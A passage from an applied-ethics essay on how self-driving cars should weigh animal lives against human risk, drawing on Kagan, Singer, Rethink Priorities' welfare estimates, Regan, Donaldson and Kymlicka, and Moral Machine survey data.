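Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, summarises the case made in the book *How to Count Animals, More or Less*. Kagan calls views like Singer's "unitarian", because they recognise only one moral status, which people and animals share. On Kagan's own view, animals have a lower status than people, and some animals have a lower status than others. If a dog's status were 0.3 and a person's 1, ten minutes of pain in the dog would count as much as three minutes of equally intense pain in the person. (The 0.3 is only an illustration, since Kagan does not assign numbers.)

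The argument's first premise is that the features that give a being moral standing, such as its mental and emotional capacities, come in degrees. The second is that a being with more of these features should count for more, unless something special prevents it.

The second premise is harder to accept. A person's ability to plan explains why death is a greater loss for a person than for a dog, but Singer already allows for that. Kagan also has to show that a toothache matters more in a being that can plan, even when the pain is no worse. In a review essay, Willem van der Deijl and a co-author reject two of Kagan's central premises, including one about the ultimate basis of moral standing.

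Kagan also defends hierarchy by considering what equal status would require. Suppose we ought to help the worst off first, and mice have much worse lives than people. If mice had the same status as people, we would have to divert enormous resources to them, which seems absurd. A unitarian can reply that the rule about helping the worst off is wrong, or that other considerations explain why we needn't devote ourselves to mice. People who would have to give up resources to help mice may also be poor judges of whether doing so is absurd.

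Kagan expects a workable hierarchy to have only about half a dozen levels, because people could not reliably apply more. For example, great apes, dolphins and squid might come just below people, followed by dogs, pigs and parrots, then rabbits, cows and squirrels, then fish, reptiles and most birds, and finally insects and spiders. A car that followed this hierarchy would protect a pig as much as a dog, and a squirrel more than a sparrow.

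None of this is meant to excuse how people treat animals now, which Kagan calls "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions". Kagan and Singer would both want a car to brake for a fox if braking delayed the trip by only a few seconds.

### The argument from marginal cases

The argument from marginal cases starts with people whose cognitive impairments are so severe that they can reason and plan no better than a dog. If moral status depends on mental capacities, these people seem to have no higher status than the dog. If they have full status anyway, something other than mental capacities must explain it, and the dog's lesser capacities are no longer a good reason to rank it lower.

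Kagan's main reply is that a severely impaired human could have been a person in the full sense, a property Kagan calls "modal personhood", and that this gives the human a higher status than an animal with similar capacities. Kagan grants that the human's status may still be lower than other people's, and admits that most of us will find this hard to accept.

The reply depends on what "could have been" means. Kagan imagines a golden retriever that starts writing poetry after taking a miraculous vitamin, and he says we should give it the same status as ourselves. But if a vitamin could do that, every dog could in some sense have been a person. Kagan can answer that modal personhood comes in degrees, and that the possibility is much more remote for a dog than for an impaired human. It is still unclear why an unrealised possibility should make anyone's pain matter more.

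Healthy adults differ in their capacities too. In a review of Kagan's *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), Jeff Sebo notes that if status comes in degrees, we have to consider ranking humans against one another. Kagan keeps the levels few and broad, so that one level covers all ordinary adults and perhaps most impaired people. Rules have to suit the limited abilities of the people who follow them, and people are bad at judging one another's capacities.

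That solution is harder to defend for a machine, which could easily store a thousand levels. But no car can measure a pedestrian's mental capacities from across the street, and few people would want one that could. A manufacturer could rank animals by level and still give every human the same weight.

Singer's view still has part of the problem, because if killing is worse when the victim has plans for the future, then killing a human who cannot plan is less bad than killing one who can, other things being equal. Singer accepts this, but many critics take it as a reason to look for a theory based on rights or relationships instead.

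### Building a weight from its parts

Neither theory supplies a number on its own. One way to calculate the animal weight for a death is:

animal weight = probability of sentience × welfare range × (years the animal loses ÷ years a human loses)

The welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states the animal can experience, with a human's range set at 1. For an injury, the formula uses hours of pain instead of years of life. It leaves out plans for the future, which Singer would count separately. Kagan would multiply the result by another number for the animal's moral status.

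The most detailed estimates of welfare ranges come from the Moral Weight Project, which the philosopher Bob Fischer led at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. His team assumed that welfare consists entirely of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally.

Since nobody can measure the intensity of a pig's pain directly, the researchers started from the functions of pleasure and pain, such as helping an animal learn and choose. They then searched the scientific literature on 11 farmed species for more than 100 proxies, traits that might indicate how intense an animal's experiences can be. The proxies include parental care, a concept of self and the ability to stop doing something that no longer earns a reward.

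The researchers used several models to turn the results into welfare ranges, and combined them using repeated random simulations. They also partly adjusted for the possibility that some animals experience more moments per second than humans do, using as evidence how fast a light must flicker before an animal sees it as steady. This adjustment is one reason some of the high estimates are above 1.

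| Animal | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Middle estimate | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Octopus | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 |
| Bee | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Crab | 0 | 0.023 | 0.414 |
| Black soldier fly | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 |
| Silkworm | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 |

These figures are already adjusted for the chance that the animal is not sentient, so multiplying them by the probability of sentience would count it twice. They compare the intensity of experiences at a single moment. Because a person lives much longer than a chicken, a figure of 0.332 for chickens does not mean that three chickens are worth one person.

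### A dog, a sparrow and the danger of braking

The project has no figure for dogs, so this example uses the pig's, 0.515. Suppose a car kills a dog that would have lived another 8 years, and that a typical person killed on the road loses 40. If each of those years would have been about as good as a year can be for a member of that species, the dog's weight relative to the person's is 0.515 × 8 ÷ 40, or about 0.1. The low estimate for pigs gives 0.001 and the high estimate gives 0.2.

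A weight of 0.1 would justify braking to save a dog even if braking had a 9% chance of killing someone, which almost nobody would accept. Rejecting some of the project's assumptions lowers the weight. Rethink Priorities says that counting goods other than pleasant experience might cut its estimates by about two-thirds. Someone who agrees with Kagan might then divide by ten for the dog's lower status. Together these changes reduce the middle weight to about 0.003 and the low one to about 0.00003, or one in 30,000.

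The exact weight makes no difference to many decisions. If braking hard on an almost empty street adds a one in a million chance of a human death, all of these weights favour braking for the dog. But if a van is so close behind that the added chance is one in 500, the unadjusted middle estimate favours braking and the low one does not.

A small bird has fewer years to lose. If a sparrow has one year left and the same welfare range as a chicken, its weight is 0.332 ÷ 40, or about one in 120. The low estimate gives one in 20,000. But most birds fly away in time whatever the car does. If braking saves the sparrow in only one case out of 100, braking justifies a human risk of at most one in 12,000 on the middle estimate and one in two million on the low one. A policy of not braking hard for birds in traffic can therefore make sense even to someone who thinks birds matter a great deal.

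Injuries need a separate calculation from deaths. If a dog lies in a ditch for ten hours and a person with a similar injury gets pain relief after half an hour, the dog's pain counts about ten times as much as the person's pain before relief (0.515 × 10 ÷ 0.5). Including the person's months of recovery may reverse that comparison, but using the same animal weight for death and injury would get at least one of them wrong.

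### How far to trust the estimates

The high estimate for a pig is about 200 times the low one. Much of this gap comes from differences between the models. Models that count brain cells give small animals very low scores, while those that count behavioural traits give them much higher ones. Studying more pigs would not settle which kind of model is right.

*Two critiques of Rethink Priorities’ Moral Weights project* reports that the count of traits gets 60% of the weight, a model based on the nervous system 30%, and a model that assumes equal welfare ranges for all species 10%. The critic objects that the count treats overlapping traits as separate evidence. A pig, for example, scores for behaviour resembling anxiety, fear, panic and depression, although an animal that shows one of these is likely to show the others. The researchers built a model that grouped related traits but left it out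 of the final estimates. Fischer concedes the double counting, but adds that if such traits do cluster across species, this is some evidence that welfare ranges don't differ very much.

The same critic points out that black soldier flies, with about 100,000 brain cells against a human's 86 billion, scored positively on 12 of 46 traits. This could mean that flies may suffer or that the traits are poor evidence of suffering, and someone who started out very doubtful about flies should lean towards the second conclusion. Fischer replies that the critic's starting figure of a 0.01% chance that flies are sentient is overconfident, given how little anyone understands consciousness.

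*Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly* identifies four decisions that each raised the project's estimates, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, but doesn't argue that any of them was wrong. In reply, Fischer asks for direct evidence that, for instance, chickens feel pain much less intensely than humans. Some other choices lowered the estimates. For example, the project's researchers treated missing data as evidence against an animal, which reduced the scores of little-studied species such as carp.

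*Weighing Animal Welfare*, the book that came out of the project, gives shrimp an average welfare range of 0.27, almost nine times the earlier middle estimate of 0.031, while the figure for pigs fell slightly to 0.44. In a June 2026 reply to *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, Fischer wrote that he had never taken the precise numbers very seriously.

Better data might not be enough, because the same measurements can support several conclusions, as *Welfare comparisons within and across species* explains. If a pig's stress hormones rise twice as much as a chicken's, the pig may be suffering more, or its body may produce more hormone for the same amount of suffering. In *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, Višak doubts that cognitive differences affect welfare at all and defends the view that all species have an equal capacity for it. On that view, the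 dog in the example would have a weight of 0.2 if it is certainly sentient.

The broad result is easier to defend than the exact numbers. In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer still holds that many farmed animals can probably feel pains not much less intense than human ones. Rethink Priorities is 65% confident that the welfare ranges of the vertebrates it studied are within a factor of ten of a human's, if those animals are sentient and only experiences matter. An engineer could reasonably use this to reject a weight of zero for dogs, but not to choose between 0.05 and 0.1.

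### When small animals swamp the sum

Many small weights can add up to a very large total. Vehicles kill 89 to 340 million birds every year in the United States. At a weight of 1/120 of a human death each, those bird deaths count as much as 0.7 to 2.8 million human deaths. By comparison, roughly 40,000 people die on American roads each year.

The totals for insects are even larger. If a fly killed by a car loses a week of life, the middle estimate for black soldier flies makes one human death count as much as about 160,000 fly deaths. If traffic kills 228 trillion insects a year, as the very rough Dutch extrapolation suggests, their deaths count as much as 1.4 billion human deaths. The high estimate gives 21 billion, more than twice the number of people alive, and the low estimate gives zero. *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* extends the same reasoning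 to microorganisms, which then outweigh all animals and humans.

One response is to restrict the method. According to the same post, Fischer thinks it does not apply to silkworms or anything at least as simple. This excludes nematodes and microbes, but not adult flies and bees.

Another response is to question the value of the fly's lost week, which the calculation counts as good. If the fly would have starved or been eaten alive, a quick death on a windscreen may not have left it worse off. Killing one insect may also leave more food for another. These doubts are serious for insects but much weaker for a well-fed pet dog.

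Kagan's hierarchy could shrink the total, but insect deaths would still outweigh the roughly 1.2 million human road deaths each year unless an insect's status were below one thousandth of a person's. A defender of the method can also accept the result. Rethink Priorities' *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results* warns against rejecting conclusions just because they are surprising, and people's intuitions about numbers in the trillions are unreliable.

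A car can't steer around a cloud of midges, so their deaths don't affect its choice between braking and swerving, even if the total harm is large. They could affect decisions about how fast to drive or whether to make the trip, and those are the decisions where it matters most whether insects are sentient. The crabs are different because a driver can see them and wait. On the middle estimate, crushing 300 crabs that each lose five years of life is almost as bad as killing a person. Even a hundredth of that harm would be a good reason to take another road.

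### Owners, rare species and ecological roles

A stray dog and a pet can suffer equally from the same injury. If the pet's death counts for more, that is mainly because people lose something too. Singer and Tse treat owners as secondary stakeholders, who should be told about the harm because the animal can't report it.

The same calculation can include the owners' loss separately. If three members of a family each lose 5% of a year's well-being, together they lose 0.15 years. Dividing by 40 gives about 0.004 of a human death. On the middle estimate, the dog's own loss is more than 25 times as large, so a pet dog should get only slightly more protection than a fox with as many years to live. On the low estimate, the family's grief is almost four times the dog's loss, so the pet should get much more protection than the fox. Designers who protect pets far more than similar wild animals are therefore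 assuming either that animals count for very little or that grief counts for much more than it does here.

Rarity doesn't make an animal's pain worse. Killing one of the last 50 members of a species matters more than killing one of 50 million because it may help to end the species. Extinction would be a loss to the people who want the species to survive, to future generations and to other animals that depend on it. Some conservationists believe that a species also has value in itself, but that value would belong to the species, not to the individual animal. Singer and Tse treat endangered species and individual animals as separate subjects, and note that writing on AI had discussed the former while neglecting the latter.

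Like a deer's passive-use value, the monetary value of a farm animal's welfare can depend entirely on what people would pay. A British report, *Provision of a method for the economic valuation of animal welfare benefits* (2025), scores the welfare of farm animals from 0 to 100 and values a higher score by what food shoppers say they would pay for it. Under this method, preventing a hen's suffering would have a lower value if shoppers stopped caring about it. Dusel (2025) describes a small but growing literature on cost-benefit analysis that counts the animals' welfare directly.

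An animal's ecological role can help or harm other animals. Killing a nursing vixen may also starve her cubs, which is a reason to give her death more weight. By the same logic, a feral cat that would have killed hundreds of small animals might get a negative weight, and a car would then have a reason to hit it. A car also can't tell a feral cat from somebody's pet in half a second. Ecological effects are better suited to decisions people make in advance, such as keeping cars away from a breeding colony, because a biologist can check the facts first.

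## Ethical theories that set priorities: human priority, animal rights and relationships

If a dog's death counts a tenth as much as a person's, the deaths of eleven dogs outweigh the death of one person. Many people reject that result, and would still object if a dog's death counted a hundredth or a thousandth as much. They object to adding up animals' deaths and comparing the total with a human life at all, and want a rule about who comes first instead.

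### Reasons to put humans first

One old defence of human priority appeals to dignity. Immanuel Kant held that a person has a worth that nothing else can equal, so nobody may trade a person for something else, however valuable. German guidelines on driverless cars take a similar position. But Kant based dignity on the ability to reason and follow moral rules, which infants lack, so the argument from marginal cases counts against this defence too.

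The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that human priority did not depend on abilities such as intelligence or self-awareness. In *The Human Prejudice*, he argued that the universe has no point of view from which humans, or anything else, are important. Humans are important to other humans, and he thought this was enough to justify giving them priority. For example, when people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send help without asking how intelligent or self-aware the victims are.

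Singer compares this attitude to racism, but Williams saw a difference. When challenged, racists usually made some further claim, such as that black people were less intelligent. These claims were false, but the racists evidently felt they needed them. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without further support. Williams also pointed out that a man who thinks the only question about women is how men should treat them is already prejudiced, because women can answer for themselves. With animals, the only possible question is how humans should treat them, because animals can't take part in the argument.

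Williams imagined benevolent aliens who offer to run human society better than humans do, though much of human culture would be lost. People who resisted in the name of humanity would be acting out of loyalty to their species, and Williams thought people already act on this loyalty when they favour humans over animals. Critics such as Julian Savulescu reply that species membership is arbitrary and that the parallel with racism is closer than Williams allowed. Grau (2016) defends Williams against both complaints in *A Sensible Speciesism?*.

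Even if loyalty is a good reason to favour humans, it doesn't settle how far to favour them. A mother may save her own child before a stranger's, but she may not run over the stranger's child to get hers to school on time. Williams regarded sympathy for animals as part of being humane, but he rejected the attempt to count all suffering impartially. He thought that anyone who really took in all the suffering in the world would want to destroy the planet to end it. People who share his doubts can resist arguments based on enormous totals of insect suffering without deciding whether a fly feels anything.

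Peter Carruthers, another defender of human priority, treats morality as a set of rules that rational agents could agree on for living together. For example, a driver who stops at a red light can expect other drivers to do the same. A deer cannot make or keep such an agreement, so Carruthers concludes that it has no moral standing of its own.

Infants, like animals, can't keep agreements, but Carruthers gives infants standing because no sharp line separates them from adults and a society that tried to draw one would invite abuse and outrage. Critics object that this makes a baby's protection depend on how adults would react. In John Rawls's version of contract theory, people choose the rules without knowing their own talents or social position, and the philosopher Tom Regan asked why they should know their species. Carruthers can answer that the rules are for beings who can follow them, but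 that assumes much of what Regan disputes.

Carruthers still thinks it is wrong to treat animals cruelly. He imagines Astrid, an astronaut who has left Earth for good and throws darts at her cat out of boredom. Nobody else will ever know, but Carruthers thinks the cruelty is enough to make her act wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* groups him with Kant among philosophers who object to harming animals only because of what it does to human morality. By this standard, an engineer who programmed a car to run over a hedgehog on an empty road to save two seconds would be acting callously. An engineer who had never thought about hedgehogs is harder to blame, although the harm to the hedgehog is the same.

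### What a carrier owes its passengers

A driver alone in a car may choose to risk a crash to save a stranger's dog, but a taxi company that makes the same choice puts its passengers at risk. They have paid for a safe journey, and in a driverless taxi they may have no brake pedal or steering wheel with which to intervene. The company therefore has a special duty to them, on top of everyone's ordinary duty not to injure people.

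This duty is a good reason not to swerve off the road for a deer. It is a weaker reason not to brake, since bus drivers have the same duty and still brake for dogs. It doesn't cover lateness, because the promise is to carry passengers safely, not as fast as possible. Passengers could agree in advance to firmer braking for animals, perhaps through a setting in the app, but they cannot agree on behalf of the van driver behind or a cyclist in the next lane.

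### Strict priority and priority above a threshold

A machine that follows strict human priority has to count risk to humans as harm, because a planner hardly ever knows for certain that a person will get hurt. The rule lets a car brake for a moose to protect the people inside, but braking for a hedgehog adds a little risk to people and removes none. Even on a street that seems empty, a passenger may have taken off a seat belt, or a motorcyclist may be about to come round the corner. The added risk of a death might be only one in a billion, but the strict rule forbids braking if it increases the risk at all.

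Under strict human priority, the animal's life can decide the matter only when the human risks are equal, and they are almost never exactly equal. A planner that calculates a human risk of 1.00 in a billion for braking and 0.99 in a billion for carrying on will carry on every time, even though the errors in its estimates are far larger than the difference between them.

The rule also fits badly with how people treat risk elsewhere. A taxi that drives at 50 km/h instead of 45 is more likely to kill a pedestrian, and the company accepts that risk to save a little time. If the company then refuses a much smaller risk to save a dog, it treats that time as more important than the dog's life. Someone could defend this by holding that every human interest, however trivial, comes before any animal interest, but that implies a car should not lose even one second for a dog, which very few people believe.

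Spending on pets also counts against the rule. If a statistical life is worth $11.6 million, as the US Department of Transportation assumes, avoiding a one-in-ten-million chance of death is worth $1.16. Dog owners often pay a vet hundreds of times as much to save a dog.

Most people who say humans come first probably have a threshold in mind. Animals count as long as the added risk to people stays below it, and above it no number of animals saved justifies the risk. Suppose the threshold is a one in ten million chance of a human death per manoeuvre. Ordinary American traffic kills roughly one person per 130 million kilometres, so this is about the risk of driving 13 kilometres. A fleet that braked hard for animals 100,000 times a year would cause at most one human death a century. If the threshold were one in a million, it could cause one a decade.

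Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to consider how often the cars will brake for animals as well as how dangerous each stop is. A threshold is also awkward because a tiny increase in risk can make the car drive into a dog it would otherwise have braked for. Below the threshold, the car still needs some way to treat a dog differently from a beetle. If its makers set a higher threshold for dogs than for pigeons, they have started to assign weights.

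### Regan and the lifeboat

Regan, the best-known defender of animal rights, would still save a person before a dog. In his preface to *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan (2004) starts from what he calls subjects-of-a-life. These individuals perceive, remember and want things, and what happens to them matters to them. Each has inherent value, which doesn't depend on how happy, clever or useful the individual is. This value is equal in all of them, so a raccoon has as much of it as a person. On this view, nobody may deliberately harm one such individual merely because others would gain more in total.

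Regan applies the argument to mentally normal mammals at least a year old, to start with animals whose minds are hard to deny. In later work he argued that birds are subjects-of-a-life and that fish may be. The kittens that Tesla's cars struggle to see are younger than his limit, but he never claimed that animals outside it lack inherent value.

Regan has two principles for cases where every available choice harms someone innocent. If the harms are comparable, we should harm the few to spare the many. Under what he calls the worse-off principle, if one individual would end up worse off than any of the others, we should spare that individual, however many others there are.

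Regan's main example is a lifeboat that can hold four but has four people and a dog aboard. If nobody goes overboard, all five will die. Regan would sacrifice the dog, because death deprives a person of more opportunities for satisfaction than it does a dog. The number of dogs makes no difference. According to the teaching notes *Jamieson (pp. 116-20) on Regan's Rights Theory*, hundreds of dogs would go overboard before one human.

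The same notes raise the question of whether Regan has given up on equal inherent value. Michael (1997), in *Environmental Egalitarianism and 'Who do you Save?' Dilemmas*, answers by distinguishing equal treatment from equally valuable lives. A doctor can treat two patients as equals and still start with the one who has more to lose. But one reader of Regan's preface observed that, by this reasoning, a person with less to lose than the dog would have to go overboard instead, which many people will find hard to accept.

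Singer accused Regan of a different inconsistency. He argued that someone willing to drown a dog to save people should also be willing to experiment on a sick dog to save people with the same illness, yet Regan opposes all experiments on animals. Regan replied that nobody is in the lifeboat because their rights were violated, whereas a laboratory animal is in the laboratory because people brought it there to use it. Gayle Dean-Bass, responding to the preface, imagined two dogs, one in the lifeboat and one in the laboratory, that are there only as companions when disaster strikes. Neither dog has been wronged earlier, so the two cases no longer differ in the way Regan described.

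Regan could give a better answer. An experimenter needs the dog's body, while the people in the lifeboat only need its place and would be just as well off if it had never been aboard. A car that hits a fox doesn't use the fox either, and nobody would be worse off if the fox hadn't been there. Regan can therefore condemn farming and animal experiments, which depend on using animals, without condemning all driving. But nobody in the lifeboat created the danger, whereas a taxi company endangers the fox by sending a car down the road.

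The worse-off principle can also favour an animal over people. Suppose hard braking would save a dog but give six people in the van behind sore necks for a week. The dog has far more to lose than any one of them, and Regan does not add up their injuries, so the car should brake. If the injuries were six broken arms, the principle would probably still favour the dog. Warren (1987), in *A Critique of Regan's Animal Rights Theory*, accepts that some animals have rights but argues that Regan's strong version has consequences no reasonable person can accept, and this may be one of them.

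Regan's principles are hard to apply to a car because they compare harms that are certain to happen, and a car's planner has to compare risks. Braking in front of the van might almost guarantee that the dog survives but add a one in a million chance that the van driver dies. If only the worst possible outcome matters, the van driver always comes first, and Regan's view becomes as rigid as strict human priority. If a risk counts in proportion to its probability, the dog probably comes first, but someone then has to decide how much worse a person's death is than a dog's, which amounts to setting an animal weight.

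### Pets, town foxes and forest deer

Regan gives a dog, a fox and a deer the same basic rights. The political philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka add rights that depend on an animal's relationship to human society. *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns* (Donaldson and Kymlicka, 2013) summarises the theory from their book *Zoopolis*. On their view, all animals have a right not to be harmed or killed for human benefit. Domesticated animals are also fellow citizens, because people brought them into society. Wild animals form sovereign communities with a right to their own territory. Foxes, pigeons and other undomesticated animals that live in towns are "denizens", residents who may stay but take no part in human society.

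Donaldson and Kymlicka compare domesticated animals with children, whose rights do not depend on having a parent to pay for their care. A car should therefore protect a stray dog as carefully as a pet. They also think that domesticated animals should share in public health care. A company whose car injures a dog would then have to get it to a vet, even if no owner appears. In return, people can expect dogs to cooperate to some extent, since most can learn to wait at a kerb.

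Town wildlife needs a different sort of protection. In GBS Schweiz's *Will Kymlicka on Animal Denizens and Foreigners in the Wilderness*, Kymlicka says that protecting a garden sparrow from hawks as we would protect a fellow citizen would mean caging it. The sparrow needs protection from human violence, but anything more would take away too much of its freedom. On this view, a car would treat hedgehogs and foxes as ordinary residents of the street and drive slowly enough to stop for them, and nobody would have to train the animals or keep them off the road.

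Donaldson and Kymlicka think people's duties to wild animals include building no new roads in their territory, sharing risks fairly, compensating for harm and providing refuges for the animals that people injure. In Hirtenfelder's podcast *Animals and the Right to Politics with Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka* (2026), Donaldson gives the example of Canada's planned high-speed railway between Toronto and Quebec City, which will cut across a corridor that animals use to move north and south. She thinks the railway can still go ahead, but only if the planners include tunnels and overpasses for animals from the start.

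A vehicle company could pay compensation for each kilometre its vehicles drive. At one cent per kilometre, a fleet of 4,000 taxis that each drove 80,000 kilometres a year would raise $3.2 million annually. At the prices Huijser and colleagues used, that would pay for about 126 kilometres of fence with underpasses. The money would not help the deer the taxis had already hit, but it could protect others in the same population.

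Critics have attacked the idea of sovereignty in particular. Hooley (2022), in *Wild Animal Protectorates*, argues that it obscures a government's duty to stop its own citizens from harming wild animals. This objection is serious for roads, because most drivers who kill deer are the government's own citizens. Papadopoulos (2022), in *Indigenizing wild animal sovereignty*, adds that wild animals have no rulers to act for them, so humans would make all the decisions.

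Papadopoulos begins with a turtle he found halfway across a road and carried to the side. The road, which he had thought of as a place for cars, ran through the turtle's habitat. He prefers the shared authority he finds in the traditions of the Algonquin of Barriere Lake, in which several communities have a claim to the same land and each leaves enough for the others. In more recent work, Donaldson and Kymlicka also describe people and animals as governing places together. Whichever theory is right, anyone who builds a road through a habitat should leave the animals a way across.

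The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane rejects much of this grouping and thinks that what people owe an animal depends on its capacities, wherever it lives. His approach would be easier to implement in a car, because a car cannot determine whether a deer at the edge of a suburb belongs to the town or the forest.

Donaldson and Kymlicka's groups may not matter much in the last second before a collision. If a car must hit either a dog or a fox, citizenship does not clearly favour the dog, because the fox has the same right not to be killed for human benefit, and Donaldson and Kymlicka deny that their groups form a moral hierarchy. The differences between groups matter more earlier, when planners choose routes and speeds, and after a collision, when somebody has to look after the injured animal.

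### Who gains from the risk

Drivers put one another in danger too. The usual justification is that the arrangement is mutual. Someone at risk from other people's cars probably also travels by car or bus, eats food that came by lorry and may one day need an ambulance. Adults can vote on how much danger from traffic to accept, and children learn to look both ways before crossing.

None of this applies to a hedgehog, which gains nothing from the journey, cannot consent to the danger and cannot learn traffic rules. Donaldson and Kymlicka note that people could include wild animals in a human scheme for managing risk only by trapping and training them. Pets are a partial exception, because a dog benefits from being driven to the vet and can learn to keep off the road.

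It doesn't follow that all driving is wrong. Growing crops and building houses also kill animals that gain nothing, and banning every such risk would make ordinary life impossible. A more modest conclusion is that the people who benefit from a journey should be the ones to spend the time or money needed to make it safer. Swerving towards a cyclist to save a dog violates this principle, because the cyclist gains nothing from the taxi's journey either.

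Slower driving passes this test because travellers mainly give up their own time. Suppose an automated car drives along a ten-kilometre forest road at dusk at 80 km/h instead of 100. The trip takes a minute and a half longer, but on a dry road the car can stop in about 46 metres instead of 69. It can therefore stop before reaching a deer that appears 60 metres ahead, and the passenger is safer too.

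If an hour of the passenger's time is worth $20, the delay costs 50 cents per trip. On a road where a car hits a deer once in 20,000 such trips, and where slowing down prevents half the collisions, that comes to $20,000 for each collision prevented. Huijser and colleagues put the cost of a deer collision at $19,089, so giving even a small weight to the deer itself would justify slowing down. On a road with a tenth as many collisions, preventing each one would cost $200,000, and slowing down would be justified only if the deer had a fairly high weight.

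Drivers behind a single slow car may also be tempted to overtake, which is dangerous on a narrow road. A lower speed limit for all traffic would reduce that problem, while a company acting alone might do better to choose another route. So the argument from imposed risk supports slower driving mainly at the times and places where animals often cross. Slowing down there does more for animals, including undetected ones, than a rule for the last second before a collision could. A company still needs such a rule for cases where a dog steps off the kerb too late for a moderate speed to help.

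### Where the views agree and where they divide

On an empty street, nearly all of these philosophers would want the car to brake for the dog, and only strict human priority, taken literally, forbids it. Williams could call braking humane, Carruthers would think it callous not to brake, and Regan, Donaldson and Kymlicka would appeal to the dog's rights.

Even people who give humans strict priority over animals should favor slower driving, because slower cars kill fewer people. If they applied that priority consistently, they would lower speeds until animals were much safer too. Wildlife crossings attract similarly broad support. Colorado's transport department counted collisions with 76 deer, among other animals, on the busy Interstate 25 in two years, according to Mongabay's *The long and winding road to safe highways* (2026). Mongabay reports that public safety and economics are among the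 motives for building crossings, so an agency may build one without believing that deer have a right to it.

Regan would save one person over any number of dogs, and so would someone who believes in human dignity. Someone who assigns weights to human and animal harms would choose the dogs if there were enough of them. Regan and believers in human priority may disagree, however, about minor injuries to people. Regan would accept several sore necks to save one dog, while a believer in human priority might not accept any.

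Human priority offers no guidance when the conflict is between animals, as when robots are used to kill feral cats to protect bettongs. Regan would oppose those robots because they deliberately kill some individuals to benefit others. Donaldson and Kymlicka's rule against killing animals for human benefit is less decisive, since the robots' defenders can say that the killing benefits bettongs.

A new road through a forest is probably the hardest case to settle by compromise. Someone who gives humans priority could approve the road if it shortened the drive to a hospital, and someone who assigns weights to human and animal interests would want to know how many animals it would kill. Donaldson and Kymlicka would refuse to build it, no matter how carefully the cars on it drove.

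## What the public says about sparing animals

Most people in surveys would save a person before a dog or a cat, and so would most of the philosophers discussed so far. But an engineer needs to know how much extra risk to people the public would accept to save an animal, and the best-known surveys did not ask that.

### The Moral Machine

The largest survey was a website called the Moral Machine. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million visitors from 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma showed a driverless car whose brakes had failed. The car could carry on and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and the visitor chose the outcome they preferred. A session had 13 dilemmas, including two in which the choice was between people and pets.

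In each pet dilemma, software put one to five dogs and cats on one side and the same number of people on the other. It drew the people from 18 characters, such as a doctor, a pregnant woman and a criminal. It also randomly varied who was in the car, which group would die if the car did nothing, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Averaging over these details let the researchers isolate the effect of species.

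The preference for sparing humans over pets was the strongest of the nine measured. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) gives its size as 0.58, which is the probability that visitors spared the humans minus the probability that they spared the pets. Since every choice spared one side or the other, visitors must have spared the humans about 79% of the time and the pets about 21%. The preferences for saving more lives (0.51) and younger lives (0.49) were nearly as strong.

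Visitors saved the pets in one choice in five, a surprisingly large share that partly depended on who the humans were. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) examines dilemmas in the same data where visitors chose between particular people and dogs. They saved a man 81% of the time if he was crossing legally, but only 66% if he was crossing illegally. For a criminal, the figures were 50% and 37%.

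In a new experiment in the same paper, people faced matching dilemmas and favoured the humans more than Moral Machine participants had. They saved the man 89% of the time when he crossed legally and 81% when he crossed illegally, and the criminal 65% and 63% of the time, respectively. The difference could come from who took part or how seriously they took the task. Either way, the Moral Machine's 79% is not a fixed measure of public opinion.

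### Dogs, cats and everything else

Awad and colleagues also ranked the characters by how often visitors spared them when they were alone on one side. The dog came just above the criminal, and the cat came last. The researchers calculate that replacing an adult with a cat lowered the chance of being spared by 16 percentage points. This is smaller than the 58-point gap between humans and pets partly because it comes from different dilemmas, in which the lone character faced a random group of up to five. Even a lone adult would often have been sacrificed to save a larger group.

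The direct comparisons don't strongly support the conclusion that people value dogs above criminals, though a ranking of this kind may suggest it. Visitors to the website split evenly when the criminal was crossing legally, and nearly two-thirds of the people in the later experiment saved the criminal.

The only animals on the website were dogs and cats, so the results do not show what people think about deer, foxes or hedgehogs, which cars hit in enormous numbers. The main analysis also left out dilemmas with pets on both sides, so it does not show whether the public would want a car to hit a cat to avoid a dog.

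### Who answered, and where

Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters by how similar their preferences were. The preference for humans over pets was much weaker in the "Southern" cluster, which contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence, than in the other two. But the researchers compared the clusters using standardised scores, which measure how far a country lies from the average relative to the spread between countries, so a cluster with a much weaker preference for humans can still clearly prefer them.

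The visitors chose to take part, and they were not typical of their countries. About 70% were male, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues tested how much this mattered by reweighting the American answers to match the census for age, sex, income and education. The strongest preferences hardly changed. But reweighting assumes that, for example, a woman of 60 who plays an online game about car crashes thinks like other women of 60. Somebody who farms or has hit a deer may answer differently from a student of the same age and income.

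### Choosing a lane in virtual reality

Clicking on a drawing is very different from driving, so Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues at Osnabrück University in Germany tested people in a driving simulation. For *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017), they had 105 people wear virtual reality headsets and drive along a suburban road. Two obstacles emerged from fog, one in each lane, and the driver chose which to hit. Sometimes one lane was empty. The 17 obstacles included objects, people, mixed groups and animals such as a dog, a goat, a boar and a deer. Drivers had four seconds to choose in some trials and one second in others.

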